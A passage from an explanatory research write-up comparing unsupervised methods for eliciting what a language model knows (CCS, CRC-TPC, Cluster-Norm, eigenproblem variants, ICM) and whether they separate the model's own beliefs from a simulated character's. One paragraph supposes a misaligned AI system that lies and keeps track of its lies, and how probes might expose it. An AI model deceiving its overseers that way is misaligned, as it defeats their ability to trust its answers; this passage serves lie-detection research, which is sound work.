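The task may also matter, because judging two mathematical solutions without writing out any reasoning is probably harder for a model of this size than recognizing a favorable review. When the model is uncertain, the professor's answer might change which solution it represents as correct, rather than only adding a second feature alongside the truth. In that case, normalization could not recover the model's original judgment.

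One could test these explanations by skipping HDBSCAN and grouping the pairs by which solution the professor supports. If normalizing within those two groups restored the probes' accuracy, poor clustering would explain the low accuracy. If accuracy stayed low, better clusters alone would not solve the problem.

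## Telling the model's own knowledge from a simulated character's

Better clusters can remove a planted word because the word is unrelated to the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues also described simulated knowledge, which is what a character represented by the model would believe. This is harder to separate from the model's own knowledge. A model can more easily predict what many different people will write if it represents what they believe, and those beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge. For example, someone who thinks that breaking a mirror brings bad luck will also reject the statement that it doesn't. A feature that encodes this person's beliefs therefore flips between the two members of a contrast pair and can have a low CCS loss.

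Stricter consistency conditions might exclude trivial distractions like "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues speculate that these wouldn't exclude simulated knowledge, because a coherent character's beliefs would satisfy them too. Their experiments with Alice don't show whether this is true, because the probes may only have compared the word Alice gave with the appended word.

Simulated knowledge also overlaps with the truth. In the notation of the worked example, let b be +1 if a character would answer "positive" and −1 if "negative". The model may encode both lt, which shows whether the appended answer is true, and lb, which shows whether it agrees with the character. If the character is right about 90% of the questions, lb and lt are equal for 90% of the pairs. A probe with 90% accuracy could therefore be a perfect detector of the character's beliefs or an imperfect detector of the model's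 knowledge.

Cluster-Norm treats the two features alike, so nothing in it favors finding the truth over finding the character's beliefs. If the pair means cluster by b, normalization removes lb and leaves 36% of the variance along lt (assuming the character's errors are spread evenly over both answers), so a probe could still find the truth. If they cluster by t, normalization removes lt and leaves part of lb, so the probe would find the character's beliefs.

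### How many sets of beliefs a model represents

The first author of the CCS paper had already considered this problem. Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, acknowledged that the CCS results don't show that researchers can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He guessed that the models of the time represented only the latter, and that a model with superhuman knowledge might represent both. His plan for telling them apart rests on four hypotheses:

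1. A model consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features. For an arbitrary question, it may help to represent the right answer and what people would say, but not what Bill Gates would say, unless the prompt asks for that.
2. Researchers can list these features, perhaps by finding one with a low CCS loss, then another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
3. One feature on the list is the model's own belief.
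4. Researchers can pick it out without labels.

Burns expected the last step to require one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight features. He thought that needing ten bits, enough for 1,024 features, would probably not be very different.

He also suggested how to find those bits. On questions that no human can answer, the feature for what a human would say should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident. A feature for what a misaligned AI system would say is harder to rule out. Burns supposed that such a system would have to keep track of its lies. If so, it should be easier to predict which questions the two features disagree on from the simulated liar's representations than from those of the model's own belief.

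Farquhar and colleagues reject the first hypothesis. They argue that language models can represent many features, and that the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities would all help predict internet text.

Both sides could be right, because Burns's claim is about the features a model computes for every question, and the other side's is about the features that would be useful to it. A model might represent Gates's opinions only when a text mentions him. The list of features would then be short for any one prompt but differ between prompts, and researchers would need to know which prompt brings out the model's own beliefs.

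Burns's test with unanswerable questions also works only if the simulated character knows less than the model, because a simulated expert who knows as much would be just as confident. Listing the sets of beliefs could be difficult too, because Roger's 20 perpendicular CCS directions might reflect many sets or a single one spread over many directions.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the probes detected knowledge, an instruction to interpret questions literally should make no difference. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, with three prompts. The default prompt is just a question about whether an answer is true. The professor prompt begins with a statement that Professor Smith was told to interpret each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and then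 introduces the professor's responses. The literal prompt keeps the instructions but doesn't mention the professor. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes, especially PCA and k-means, were more accurate with the literal and professor prompts than with the default one. The differences were less systematic in the other models.

Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so they mainly used CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions. These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B:

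| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC, Burns-Norm | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CRC-TPC, Cluster-Norm | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS, Burns-Norm | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS, Cluster-Norm | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The choice of normalization changed no result by more than one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues conclude that Cluster-Norm does not address the problem of simulated knowledge. They think the prompt changed the knowledge feature itself, and that there was no distracting feature to remove. They call this a critical limitation because the aim is to elicit the model's knowledge, not a simulated entity's.

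They are right that the method was not designed for this problem, but the experiment is weak evidence that simulation caused the differences. The literal prompt names no character, yet it does as well as the professor prompt with CRC-TPC and nearly as well with CCS. Adding the professor accounts for at most three of the ten or eleven points that CCS gains. The instructions alone might lead the model to imitate a careful speaker, but if that counts as simulation, almost any change of wording could too.

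Mistral's direct answers don't fit the simulation reading well either. They were right 72% of the time with the default prompt, 71% with the literal prompt and 65% with the professor prompt. A model simulating a well-informed professor should have given better answers. Llama-3-8B did improve slightly, from 69% with the default prompt to 72% with the professor prompt, but it fell to 64% with the literal prompt.

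The supervised probe's results suggest a different explanation, that the wording may only have changed how salient the truth was. The probe's accuracy was 81% with all three prompts, so the truth was equally easy to read from the activations with labels. In Laurito and colleagues' plots of the pair differences, the direction that separates true from false lies slightly closer to the direction of greatest variance with the literal and professor prompts. If salience is the explanation, some other feature competes with truth under the default prompt, and Cluster-Norm failed to remove it. One could check by training a supervised probe with one prompt and testing it with another. If it stayed accurate, the truth would lie along much the same direction in both cases.

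A clearer test of simulated knowledge would need a character known to hold false beliefs. Professor Smith has no such beliefs, and the Alice who dislikes capitalism gives wrong answers about companies on purpose but presumably knows the right ones.

Laurito and colleagues also ran the experiment on TruthfulQA, but under every prompt, accuracy varied too much between probes to support a conclusion. They leave open whether a model's knowledge, understood as its ability to answer a question under any prompt, differs from simulated knowledge. If it doesn't, a prompt that makes the probes more accurate may simply be a better way to reach what the model knows.

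### Finding every contrastive direction

Cluster-Norm is meant to remove unwanted contrastive features, whereas Schouten and Bloem try to find all the contrastive directions. They started from their finding that CCS depends more on its confidence term than on its consistency term. The confidence term is usually justified as preventing a probe from always outputting 0.5. Schouten and Bloem prevented this in other ways, by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and excluding directions along which the training data don't vary, but probes trained for consistency alone averaged only 58% to 77%.

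Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency means little along a direction with low variance, because both members of every pair lie close to zero there and their positions nearly cancel regardless of what the direction encodes. The confidence term avoids such directions by favoring salient ones, whether or not they encode the contrast that researchers want. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the variance along each direction.

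Let X and Y again be the positions of a pair's two members along a direction. CRC-TPC maximizes E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]. The paper's main method drops the first two terms and maximizes −2E[XY], which is large when the members of a pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. Maximizing this term is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that produces a full set of perpendicular directions and a score, or eigenvalue, for each. Unlike CCS, the method doesn't depend on random starting weights.

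In the worked example, after Burns-Norm, the combination of answer and word scores 8, truth scores 2 and the word itself scores −18. The distracting combination still ranks above truth. A variant that divides −2E[XY] by E[X²] + E[Y²] gives both a score of 1, so it no longer favors the stronger feature, but it can't distinguish them.

The main method was about as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable. Using activations from the final full stop, it scored between 93% and 99% on the three datasets where CRC-TPC had dropped to near chance.

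The approach was most informative on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. One question is whether a host's guests are more likely to be gracious or to go hungry after he serves dinner. The top direction did little better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples at its extremes and saw that it tracked whether the chosen outcome was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS probes. The second component of ordinary PCA reached 71%, so the improvement came from looking beyond the first direction, not from the new objective.

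COPA is a case of distraction, since the pleasantness of an outcome is not anyone's belief about what is likely. For simulated knowledge, the method could help list the candidates, which is Burns's second step, but not choose among them. Schouten and Bloem recognized sentiment by reading examples and truth by comparing the predictions with labels. Reading examples would be less useful for telling the model's knowledge from that of a character who is usually right.

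The list might not separate such a character from the truth. Suppose the model encodes lt and lb equally strongly along perpendicular directions, and the character is right 90% of the time. The eigenproblem then returns their sum, with a score of 3.6, and their difference, with a score of 0.4. Neither direction is the model's knowledge, since the sum is zero whenever the character is wrong and the difference is zero whenever the character is right.

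### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a pretrained model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable. It scores a set as follows:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of logical inconsistencies)

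The model calculates the probability of each label given all the other labeled examples, and α sets the relative weight of the score's two parts. The inconsistencies are simple, such as labeling two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions along the way. It keeps every change that raises the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to help escape poor early choices. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

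ICM reached 77.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 67.0% for CCS, and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0%. Fine-tuning on the correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%. Wen and colleagues helped CCS by using its best layer and the better reading of "true", but ICM had the advantage of retraining the model, while CCS trains only a linear probe.

ICM fails when the wanted concept is not salient. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Labels based on the sun would presumably also predict one another well, but nothing in the setup directed the search toward them.

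Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. It is a stricter requirement on the labels than the one in CCS, but a character's beliefs can also meet it. If the examples contain the answers of someone who believes in astrology, a good text predictor should predict more such answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes ICM and related methods as a search for behavior that is as compressible and jointly predictable as possible. The behavior of a character with simple, firm opinions could fit that description well.

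Two results count against particular characters, though neither rules out a well-informed one. Someone who held common misconceptions would do badly on TruthfulQA, so ICM's 90.9% suggests that it did not settle on that point of view. When the task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached about 80% accuracy and human annotators reached 60%, so ICM was not merely reproducing their answers.

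Wen and colleagues also found that models learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. The result would also make sense if the errors reflected a simulated character's point of view, since those errors would be systematic too.

ICM has not been shown to overcome distracting features either. Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute on the political statements in LIAR, and its labels matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness. Political leaning could be an ordinary distracting feature here, but a model simulating a committed partisan might label the statements in much the same way.
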